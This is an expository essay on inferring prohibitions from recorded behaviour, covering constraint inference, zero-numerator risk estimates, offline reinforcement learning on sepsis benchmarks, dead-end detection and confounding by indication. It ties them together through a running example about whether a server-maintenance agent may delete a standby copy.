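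A partner's behaviour can help show whether someone was able to take an action. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of robots carrying an object together. One robot in each pair had a hidden limit, such as a joint that could turn only slowly. If this robot never made a certain movement, it might have been unable to, or the task might not have required it. But a real limit forces the other robot to compensate.

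In a test with two robot arms on fixed bases, the learner saw two demonstrations. Its error in inferring one robot's limits was 0.037 when it used only that robot's actions and 0.019 when it used both robots' actions, where 0 is perfect. In the simplest task, carrying a rod in two dimensions, the partner's actions no longer helped once there were four demonstrations. The learner also knew the robots' goals and had a correct model of how they chose their actions, and an observer would usually know less about colleagues in an office. Still, if engineers always called in a database administrator when a standby copy needed attention, that would suggest they lacked access or skill rather than that a general rule forbade touching it.

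### States from which failure is inevitable

A careful driver avoids crashes and also avoids situations in which a crash can no longer be prevented. On a narrow forest track, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. A careful driver will therefore never be 15 metres from a tree straight ahead at that speed. The car has not hit anything at that point, but it is too late to prevent the crash.

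Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers this larger region. The failure set $F$ contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as the car touching the tree. The larger region is the backward reachable tube, $\text{BRT}(F)$, which contains $F$ and every state from which the driver cannot guarantee avoiding $F$ under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind.

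The proof first shows that an expert driver who avoids only $F$ behaves just like one who avoids the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in $F$, so a driver who stays out of $F$ also stays out of the tube. $F$ is part of the tube, so a driver who stays out of the tube also stays out of $F$. The two rules therefore allow the same drives, and the same drives are best under both, so perfect demonstrations cannot show which rule the driver had in mind.

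Qadri and colleagues then work out which region the learner will mark as forbidden. An imitating agent starts without any constraint and, because the model makes its behaviour partly random, has some chance of visiting every state. The learner trains a classifier to tell the agent's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state $s$ the score

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

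where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. The expert's behaviour is also partly random, so outside the tube the expert has some chance of visiting every state and the score is finite. The learner therefore forbids exactly the tube.

This last step requires an expert who has some chance of visiting every safe state. Real drivers do not behave this way, and the formula also gives an infinite score to a harmless clearing that nobody had a reason to visit. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations from many tasks reduce this problem.

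#### The same tree and different brakes

The tree is in the same place for every vehicle, but the tube depends on the vehicle's brakes. The constraint learned from the car forbids being less than 25 metres from the tree at 20 m/s. A sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² can stop in 20 metres, so the constraint is a false prohibition between 20 and 25 metres. A loaded lorry that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, so the constraint is a false permission between 25 and 40 metres. At 30 metres, for example, the lorry will hit the tree at 36 km/h even under full braking.

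The lorry would be safe if its software planned ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, because it would start braking early enough to stay out of the car's tube. Qadri and colleagues argue that planning around a more agile vehicle's tube can make a sluggish vehicle too cautious. This doesn't seem to follow if, as they assume, the sluggish vehicle's tube contains the agile one's. Any drive that keeps the lorry out of its own tube also keeps it out of the car's smaller tube, so the borrowed constraint doesn't rule out anything the lorry could safely do. The danger comes from checking only the lorry's present state against the constraint. Planning ahead doesn't remove the sports car's unnecessary caution, however.

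Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. They let the agile car adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the sluggish car by up to 0.7. They collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the data for each car. They also calculated the true tubes from the equations of motion. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse. The sluggish car had the larger tube even though the obstacle was identical for both cars.

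For the agile car, the tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers commonly test constraint inference on agile systems, which makes the method appear to recover the true failure set. Tests on a robot that can stop almost instantly are a poor guide to whether a learned constraint will suit a robot that takes longer to stop.

#### Demonstrations from different vehicles

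The extra data needed here are demonstrations by people or machines with different abilities. Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning one constraint per vehicle and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the car, the lorry and the sports car, the forbidden distance from the tree at 20 metres per second would be 20 metres, and adding vehicles with better brakes would shorten it. Each new vehicle would then have to add its own stopping distance to the combined constraint. But if even one of the learned constraints leaves out a real obstacle, the combined constraint leaves it out too.

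Engineers and software agents also differ in how well they can stop a problem from getting worse. If a forced restart fails, an engineer in the building can replace a part, but a software agent can't, so the agent may be unable to recover from a failure that the engineer could fix. On the other hand, an agent that watches a server every second may be able to do safely what a busy engineer can't. Separate records for on-site and remote engineers would help show which habits depend on being able to reach the machine.

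### Different aims and low rewards

People also leave an action alone because it doesn't get them what they want, and with only one task this can look just like obedience. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact version of this for soft constraints, which cap the expected total cost. Suppose that the cap can be met and that the model favours some randomness in people's choices. (The formal conditions are slightly more general.) Then the best behaviour under the cap is also the best behaviour without any cap for someone with the lower reward

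$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \xi^* c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is the cost and $\xi^* \ge 0$ is a penalty rate just high enough to keep the total cost within the cap. An observer who sees only the behaviour can describe it either as obedience to a rule or as a dislike of the costly actions.

The overlap also appears in the algorithms. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth prove that if a learner can scale a constraint function up or down freely, the separate weight $\lambda$ in Kim and colleagues' game is unnecessary. They also prove that constraint inference then becomes a case of ordinary reward inference for a broad class of functions. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of robot-control benchmarks.

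The rate $\xi^*$ depends on the original reward, the cap and how the world responds to actions, so a penalty learned in one task may be wrong in the next. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward is sure to carry over to new dynamics and constraints only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. According to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), a learner that sees suboptimal behaviour would also probably settle on constraints that make the behaviour look optimal.

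#### How a second aim helps

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that people can share a constraint even when no shared penalty would explain their behaviour. Suppose a city allows each driver to use the bus lane on at most one trip in ten. The lane saves Ana one minute per trip and Ben five, and both use it on exactly one trip in ten. If Ana held back only because she disliked the lane, her dislike would have to offset exactly one minute saved, because otherwise she would use the lane either always or never. Ben's would have to offset exactly five minutes, so no single level of dislike explains both drivers' behaviour, although the city's rule does.

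An absolute ban is harder to identify this way, because a large enough penalty would also keep everyone out. In the earlier example, where the short route was worth 10 and the long one 9, a penalty of 1.5 was enough to explain why people took the long one. If the short route is worth 20 to a second group and they also avoid it, the penalty must be at least 11. Each group that avoids the route despite a stronger reason to take it raises this minimum. Eventually it may not matter much in practice whether the learner calls it a ban or a penalty.

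Lindner and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't require knowing anyone's goals. It summarises each person's behaviour by average features, such as speed, and treats any mixture of the demonstrated averages as safe. They prove that this is the largest set of behaviours that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe, provided that the true costs are linear in the features. This condition can easily fail. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, their average position is at the tree, so the method could count hitting it as safe. Kim and colleagues also object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

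#### Grass-lovers and rock-lovers

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to recover people's aims and their shared constraint together. They extend Scobee and Sastry's likelihood calculation to a population with several types of people:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k} p_k \, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

This is the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ that breaks no constraint in $C$. The share of people of type $k$ is $p_k$, their reward is $R_k$, and $Z_k(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R_k}$ over all permitted trajectories. The algorithm is not given each person's type, so it estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type. It then adjusts each type's reward to fit and adds the constraints that most improve the fit for the whole population. It repeats these steps several times.

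In the main example, ten paths came from simulated walkers who preferred grass and ten from walkers who preferred rocks, and neither type could enter water. The algorithm had to distinguish the first group's dislike of rocks from the ban on water, which applied to everyone. It recovered both preferences and marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither type had visited.

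On a five-by-five grid, the inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same aims. If each tile is either right or wrong, these errors correspond to less than one, about six and about nine wrong tiles out of 25.

Separating the aims seems to account for only a small part of the improvement over the earlier methods. In another test, Shah and colleagues ran their algorithm on 50 random datasets with two types of walkers, once allowing for two types and once forcing it to assume only one. The error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one. The F1 score, which combines the share of forbidden tiles that the algorithm found with the share of its prohibitions that were correct, was 0.907 with two types and 0.891 with one. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets. The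 rest of the improvement may come from learning the reward instead of taking it as given. Even with two types, about 13% of the tiles that the algorithm marked as forbidden were allowed.

#### Records of what people wanted

To distinguish a low reward from a prohibition, the log should record what people were trying to achieve and include people who had something to gain from the avoided action. The server log could record how urgently customers needed each server. If engineers often restored from a snapshot when nobody was waiting but rarely when customers were, they probably avoided it because it takes too long. If they avoided an action regardless of urgency, even when it would have been the quickest fix, a prohibition would be more plausible.

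Identifying a constraint everywhere takes an impractical variety of tasks, but Kim and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for future tasks drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. With enough tasks, the learner can find a constraint under which, on average, it is nearly as safe as the experts and earns nearly as much reward. The number of tasks sufficient for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, although halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee concerns an average over tasks, it offers little protection in a situation that arises once in many thousands of incidents, which may be the only kind in which anyone would want to delete a standby copy.

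## What can be said about an action with almost no recorded outcomes

Suppose the server company's log recorded everything the engineers acted on, including the state of the backups. It would still contain no outcomes for deleting the standby copy, because nobody ever deleted it.

### Absent by rule or by chance

A treatment can be missing from the records of some kinds of patient for two reasons. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, call the gap deterministic if such patients cannot get the treatment, and random if they could have got it but none happened to. Under current guidelines, doctors do not give clot-dissolving drugs more than 24 hours after a stroke, so that gap is deterministic. A stroke registry might have a random gap if it included nobody aged 70 to 73 whose clot a surgeon removed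 through a catheter, because few patients of that age came in. A larger registry would probably fill the gap in ages, but not the gap after 24 hours.

For a random gap with data on both sides, Churilov and colleagues pass on a recommendation to interpolate cautiously, since results at 69 and 74 are a reasonable guide to results at 71. If the gap is at the edge of the data, they prefer to drop those patients and draw no conclusion about them. Deterministic gaps worry them most. Any estimate for clot-dissolving drugs at 30 hours would come from a curve fitted to patients treated sooner, and the guideline exists because its writers thought later patients were different.

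Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025), in *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, describe several reasons a group may have no chance of receiving a treatment. The treatment may make no sense for them, like an intrauterine device for someone without a uterus. It may be so dangerous for them that doctors don't give it, like clozapine for people with a history of bone marrow suppression. Or it may not have existed yet, like a COVID vaccine in 2019. They also found it surprisingly hard to think of cases where treatment is truly impossible. A doctor could physically give clozapine to a patient with that history, and there would be an outcome, but almost nobody has observed it.

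Deletions may be missing from the log because some servers have no standby copy, because the company banned deletions after an earlier disaster, or because the delete command is newer than the log. Only the ban suggests that deletion is harmful, and the company would have to check its policies and software history to find out whether there was one.

### The rule of three

When people have taken an action a number of times without harm, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on its risk. If the risk is $p$ per use and the uses are independent, the chance of $n$ uses in a row without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

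$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three for $n$ above 30. They were surgeons responding to colleagues who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

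The smaller the acceptable risk, the more harmless uses the rule requires. To show that an action causes harm less than once in 10,000 uses, people have to take the action about 30,000 times without harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases from causes unrelated to the drug, so they added a comparison group.

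A record with no bad outcomes can also be consistent with a risk far above normal. In an example from *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a company follows 6,000 patients on a new drug for six months each and sees no liver failure. That is 3,000 patient-years, so the upper limit on the rate is 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If the rate among people not taking the drug is 1 per 100,000, the trial has ruled out only rates more than 100 times as high.

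The server log contains no deletions of a standby copy, so $n$ is zero and $3/n$ is undefined. The exact formula still works, but $(1-p)^0$ equals 1 for every $p$. The log would therefore contain no recorded harm whatever the risk, and we can't use it to exclude any risk from 0 to 1. Even one deletion followed by data loss would exclude only risks below 5% at the same 95% level.

The rule does give an upper limit on how often engineers choose deletion. They had 100,000 opportunities and took none, so the limit is 3 in 100,000. This makes it very unlikely that deletion is an ordinary part of the job that the log happened to miss. It doesn't show that a ban exists, because if engineers delete a standby copy once in 100,000 incidents on average, a log of this length will still contain no deletions 37% of the time.

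Suppose the company deleted standby copies on purpose to measure the risk. It would need about 150 deletions without a loss to show that the risk is below the 2.0% loss rate of ordinary restarts. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of completing all 150 without a loss would be only 22%. The test conditions must also resemble the situation of interest, because thousands of deletions without a loss on idle test servers would be weak evidence about deletion on a server whose main copy is failing.

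### Where a number comes from when there are no data

An analyst may still need a single number for the risk, for instance to compare deletion with leaving a full disk alone. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain how to get one with Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing the data. A convenient family of priors has two settings, $a$ and $b$, and amounts to having already seen $a$ harms in $a+b$ uses. After $n$ uses without harm, the estimated risk is

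$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Someone who expects the new agent to resemble the old one might choose a prior equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, and would then estimate the risk at 0.022%. A uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any data are seen, gives an estimate of 0.59%, about 27 times as high.

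If $n$ is zero, the estimate is just $a/(a+b)$, the mean of the prior the analyst chose. A uniform prior gives deletion a 50% chance of losing data, while a prior based on ordinary restarts gives it 2%, and the log contains no evidence for choosing between them.

Choosing a high estimate to be safe doesn't always help. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who was screened for rare metabolic disorders and had the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and nobody had yet seen one. With the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, her chance was 1.8%. With a rate of zero it was 100%, and with an estimate based on expert advice it was 5.3%. The high estimate seemed cautious but made a serious illness look less likely. Similarly, assuming a high risk for deletion makes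 every alternative look better, including leaving the full disk alone.

### Filling the gaps in a hospital benchmark

A learner that plans several steps ahead needs information about which situation each action leads to, as well as how risky the action is. Someone who builds a simulator from records therefore has to invent the consequences of actions people rarely took.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much made-up consequences matter in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator that other researchers built from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments in each. Its builders estimated the consequences of a treatment only if doctors had given it more than 20 times in that state. This left 2,238 supported pairs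 of state and treatment, and 15,587 whose consequences the builders had to make up.

The software can handle an unsupported treatment in two ways. The default mean rule gives it the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state, while the terminate rule assumes that it kills the patient. Survival scores 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is the share of patients who survive under it. A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule, about the same as the real doctors, and 0.01 under the terminate rule.

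The mean rule makes random treatment look good because, in a typical state, it assigns about 22 untested treatments the results of the three that doctors used. The terminate rule lowers the doctors' score too, because it counts every patient who received at least one unsupported treatment as dead, and nearly half of the doctors' patients did.

#### Bounds on the true value

Alif and colleagues prove that the true value lies between these two results, under one assumption. Let $J_{\text{term}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$ be the values of policy $\pi$ under the two rules, and let $J^*(\pi)$ be its true value:

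$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi) \;\le\; J^*(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

The lower bound requires no assumption about the missing treatments. A patient's course under the terminate rule is the same as in reality until the first unsupported treatment. The rule then assigns the worst possible outcome, so the real outcome cannot be worse.

The upper bound requires what Alif and colleagues call no hidden benefit. If $M(s)$ is the set of supported treatments in state $s$ and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the mean rule, then every unsupported treatment $a$ that the policy might use must satisfy

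$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{|M(s)|}\sum_{a' \in M(s)} \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a'\big]$$

The assumption is that giving the rare treatment once and then continuing with the policy is no better, on average, than giving one of the usual treatments and then continuing. This would be true if, for example, rare treatments worked like the usual ones but carried some extra risk of death. Nobody can check the assumption from the benchmark. It is close to the assumption behind constraint inference, that competent people don't leave good options unused, and it fails for the same reasons, such as when nobody considered an option.

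Without the assumption, the upper bound rises to $J_{\text{term}}(\pi) + p_\pi$, where $p_\pi$ is the chance that the policy gives a patient at least one unsupported treatment. The policy's value equals this bound if every such patient survives.

| Policy | Patients given an unsupported treatment | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Upper bound without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
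| BCQ, a common learning method, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The last column implies that the benchmark's supported data cannot rule out that random treatment is better than the best supported policy. Hardly anyone would believe that random treatment is better, but their reasons would come from medical knowledge rather than from the benchmark.

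One policy certainly beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues applied this test to 50 policies learned from each of 50 simulated datasets. Among the pairs in which at least one policy could use an unsupported treatment, only 6.6% had a certain winner without the assumption. With it, 46.3% did, but half of the results that needed the assumption could fail if rare treatments had just 9% of their largest possible benefit.

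The same bounds apply to the server log. Suppose an agent deletes the standby copy in a random 1% of incidents and does an ordinary restart in the rest. Its overall loss rate is between 1.98%, if deletion never loses data, and 2.98%, if it always does. An agent that only restores snapshots has a loss rate of about 1.2%, so it is safer whatever the loss rate of deletion, still assuming that nothing is hidden. Knowing nothing about an action therefore adds little uncertainty to the overall loss rate of an agent that seldom takes it. But someone deciding whether to forbid deletion needs to know what happens in that 1% of incidents, where the loss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

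#### Tests on simulators with known answers

ICU-Sepsis has no true answers to check against, so Alif and colleagues repeated the exercise on systems they knew completely. On a sepsis simulator with 606 states and 8 treatments, they kept the true consequences of the supported treatments and compared policies as before. The test identified 152,237 winners, all of them correct. Of these, 110,330 followed from the theorem without any assumption, so they could not have been wrong. The other 41,907 relied on the assumption that there was no hidden benefit, which was good enough on this simulator.

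They also generated artificial decision problems, deliberately making the rare actions beneficial in some of them. In these problems, 2,342 of the 3,459 results that needed the assumption were wrong.

A real benchmark has to estimate the consequences of supported treatments too. When Alif and colleagues did so from simulated hospital records, 10.6% of the declared winners were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% on the artificial problems. Most of these errors were in comparisons between policies that never used an unsupported treatment, so the choice of rule did not affect them. In one setting with 2,000 simulated patients, five methods were declared better than a simpler one a total of 89 times, and the simpler one was actually better in all 89 cases.

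The rule of three makes this less surprising. If doctors give a treatment 21 times in some state and nobody dies, it passes the benchmark's threshold for support, but a death rate of 13% is within the 95% limit. Resampling the hospital records to allow for such errors cut the share of wrong winners from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven settings on both kinds of system, but it also cut the share of pairs with a declared winner from 80.2% to 49.6%. Intervals with a proper 95% guarantee were too wide to separate any pair. The bounds also don't account for factors missing from the data. When the benchmark left out whether patients had diabetes, which the simulated doctor could see, 43.7% of the declared winners were wrong.

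### How cautious learning turns "unsupported" into "avoid"

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log, without letting it try actions itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central danger as having to estimate the consequences of actions the agent has never seen. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose 20 actions with little or no data in the log all have a true value of 0.70, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.89. An agent that could try the chosen action would soon correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

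*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) provides a recent example of over-optimism, from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Its researchers compared the values that learners assigned to their own policies with values from fitted Q evaluation, a separate calculation that estimates how well a fixed policy would do. Across about 450 runs, the learners' own values were 5 to 131 times larger. (Fitted Q evaluation has its own assumptions, so these ratios don't measure the distance from the truth.)

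Most remedies make the learner pessimistic about actions that the log doesn't support. One of the best known is conservative Q-learning, which Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe as adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective. In its usual form, the learner minimises

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{log}})\Big]$$

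Here $\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}$ measures how badly the estimates fit the recorded outcomes, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $a_{\text{log}}$ is the action the person in the log took, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the estimates are. Inside the brackets, the sum lowers all the estimates, the highest ones most, and the last term raises the estimate for the recorded action. Together they lower an action's estimate whenever the action's share of $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is greater than its share of the log.

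For the server log, suppose the learner starts with equal estimates for all four actions, giving each a 25% share. Engineers chose ordinary restarts in 96.88% of incidents, so the penalty raises that estimate. They chose snapshot restores in only 2.08%, so the penalty lowers that estimate, even though snapshot restores had the lowest loss rate. The recorded outcomes of 2,080 snapshot restores then move the estimate back towards its proper value. Deletion never appears in the log, so the penalty always lowers its estimate and there are no outcomes to correct it, which would be equally true if deletion were harmless.

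The terminate rule is blunter. Alif and colleagues point out that it resembles MOReL, an offline method that sends the agent to a final state with the worst reward as soon as it reaches a region with too little data. No unsupported action can then be better than a supported one, so the best policy in effect treats everything the log does not support as forbidden. Liu and colleagues dismissed a similar rule as a trivial solution to constraint inference.

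#### What pessimism protects and what it costs

Pessimism protects against a real danger. On ICU-Sepsis, the unrestricted BCQ policy could have a value anywhere from 0.705 to 0.802, even if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. The same method restricted to supported treatments has a value of 0.803. The restriction removes a possible loss of almost 10 lives per 100 patients without lowering the benchmark score.

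The benchmark could not have shown any harm from avoiding unsupported treatments. The mean rule treats an unsupported treatment as an average of the supported ones, and the terminate rule treats it as fatal, so a rare treatment is never the best choice under either rule. Alif and colleagues prove that choosing only supported treatments loses nothing under these rules, however well the rare treatments actually work.

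In the sepsis simulator, the true loss from restricting a policy to what the doctors did could be measured, and it depended on the doctors. Death scored −1 and recovery scored 1, and the best possible policy was worth 0.437. The restricted policy lost nothing when the doctors nearly always chose the best treatment. It lost 0.117 when they rarely gave vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and 0.499 when they withheld antibiotics, which left even the best restricted policy slightly below zero. A cautious learner trained on that last group's records would avoid antibiotics because the doctors had withheld them.

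Pessimism works well when people avoided an action because it was harmful, but not when they avoided it by mistake. A prohibition learned through pessimism is a default for situations without evidence. It may be sensible for deleting standby copies, but whether to forbid, permit or ask depends on how bad each error would be. It would help if the agent tracked which prohibitions came from recorded harm and which from a lack of records, because a few supervised trials might overturn the second kind.

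### Learning from recorded failures

Some logs contain many failures, because people took actions that turned out badly or because the situation was already dangerous. A learner can then base its prohibitions on recorded harm rather than on what people avoided. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) does this with the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died.

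Fatemi and colleagues look for dead ends, which are states from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. These are similar to the region from which a car can no longer avoid a tree, but the researchers identify them from what happened to patients rather than from where experts refused to go. A record of a treatment going badly in similar patients may be enough to advise against it, whereas finding the best treatment, which they don't try to do, would require knowing the results of all the alternatives.

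The method trains two neural networks. The first, the D-network, learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. Its ideal output, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, has a useful meaning: $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the probability that the patient dies after treatment $a$ even if every later treatment is the best possible. The second, the R-network, learns from a reward of 1 for recovery and serves as a check. Fatemi and colleagues then limit how often a policy may choose the treatment:

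$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\le\; 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, for example, a policy that obeys this limit will choose it at most 20% of the time. The limit bans a treatment completely only if it makes death certain. Someone would still have to choose the level of risk at which a treatment must never be used.

Fatemi and colleagues flagged a treatment when the first network's output was below −0.25 and the second's was below 0.75. They chose the thresholds that gave the fewest errors. They tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. The networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The estimates began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the first flag.

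#### Treatments without records

Unsupported actions remain a problem even when the log includes failures. The D-network estimates a treatment's danger on the assumption that the best possible treatment follows at every later step, so it has to score treatments that doctors never tried in those later states. If it wrongly predicts that one of these would save the patient, it will underestimate the danger of the present treatment. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that such overestimates of untried treatments lead to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. A learned rule would therefore permit more actions that it should forbid.

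To limit extreme errors when judging a whole state, they use the median score of the 25 treatments instead of the best one. This may not help much, because in ICU-Sepsis, which comes from the same hospital database, a state has on average only about three supported treatments. The median score therefore probably belongs to a treatment with very little data.

In 2023, Killian and colleagues extended the method to estimate the whole range of a treatment's outcomes rather than only the average. Their version then averages the worst part of that range, such as the worst 10%. This measure, called conditional value at risk, is never higher than the ordinary average, so at the same threshold it gives a warning at least as early. They report that it warned 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

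Their version also includes the penalty from conservative Q-learning. In the D-network, a low value means a high risk of death, so the penalty makes treatments that are absent from the log look deadly. The network then wrongly permits fewer dangerous treatments, but a flag can mean either that a treatment preceded deaths or that doctors hardly ever gave it.

The server log records 1,988 data losses, so the same approach could help identify when a forced restart is likely to go wrong. But there would be no failures from which to learn about deletion. Reports from other companies, such as the one about PocketOS, could supply some, but deletions that cause no trouble rarely make the news, so the reports would not show how often deletions go wrong.

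Even where failures are plentiful, a flag shows only that a treatment tends to come before death, which could be because doctors keep some treatments for patients who are already close to dying. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the patients who died and those who survived looked very similar until shortly before the first flag. That is some evidence that treatment made a difference, but they could compare the patients only on what the hospital had recorded.

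## How unrecorded circumstances make dangerous actions look safe and useful ones look dangerous

A treatment that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can look deadly even if it helps, because an analyst may blame the drug for harm that the disease caused. Pharmacoepidemiologists, who study the effects of medicines in large populations, call this bias "confounding by indication". According to *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, it occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, is associated with the outcome.

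*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports that in Finland, men who took diuretics, which make the body pass more water, appeared to die of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of men who didn't. The risk was highest, at 3.2 times, in men who took low doses for a year or less before the end of follow-up. If the drugs had caused these deaths, it should have been highest in men who took large doses for years. Many of the men who took low doses for a short time were probably already very ill when their doctors prescribed a diuretic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors can similarly appear to cause bleeding in the stomach or gut, because people at risk of such bleeding are more likely to get them.

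Confounding by contraindication makes a drug look safer than it is, because doctors withhold it from the patients they expect it to hurt. The classic case, according to *Beta-blocker use and COPD mortality*, is the use of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, in people with the lung disease COPD. Doctors have historically hesitated to prescribe them to these patients. If those who got them anyway had healthier lungs, that could explain why beta-blockers seem to protect people with COPD.

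This second bias is especially dangerous for a machine that learns prohibitions from outcomes. The more reliably people avoid an action when it would do harm, the safer it looks in the cases where they do take it.

A causal diagram shows where both biases come from. For the server log, the diagram links "fresh backup", "forced restart" and "data loss" with arrows from cause to effect. The arrow from the forced restart to data loss represents the effect the company wants to know. Another arrow runs from the backup to the forced restart, because engineers check for a backup before deciding whether to force a restart. A third runs from the backup to data loss, because engineers can use a backup to recover what the restart destroyed. The restart and the loss are therefore connected both directly and through the backup. Statisticians call the second connection a backdoor path. An analyst can block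 it by comparing only incidents with the same backup status, but only if the log records that status.

Medical records often lack the equivalent information. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* warns that insurance and billing data may contain little or nothing about why a doctor prescribed or withheld a drug. Even clinical records may mention the reason only in free text that researchers can't access. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* reviewed 117 articles, of which 38 named confounding by indication, more than any other specific kind of confounding.

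### The missing backup column

Suppose the server company goes through its old backup records and works out which of the 100,000 incidents had a fresh backup. It finds the following:

| | Fresh backup | No fresh backup | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Forced restarts | 1,000 (5%) | 40 (0.05%) | 1,040 (1.04%) |
| Data losses after a forced restart | 10 (1%) | 16 (40%) | 26 (2.5%) |

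The original log contains only the last column. Its loss rate of 2.5% is low because engineers nearly always had a backup when they forced a restart. If an agent forced a restart in every incident, it would lose data in 32.2% of them.

Both figures are averages of the same two loss rates, 1% and 40%, but with different weights. Let $A = a$ mean a forced restart, $Y = 1$ a data loss and $L$ the backup status. The rate in the log is

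$$\sum_l P(Y=1 \mid a, l)\, P(l \mid a) = \frac{1000}{1040} \times 1\% + \frac{40}{1040} \times 40\% = 2.5\%$$

while the rate if every incident led to a forced restart is

$$\sum_l P(Y=1 \mid a, l)\, P(l) = 0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 32.2\%$$

The first average uses how common backups were when engineers forced a restart, and the second uses how common they were overall.

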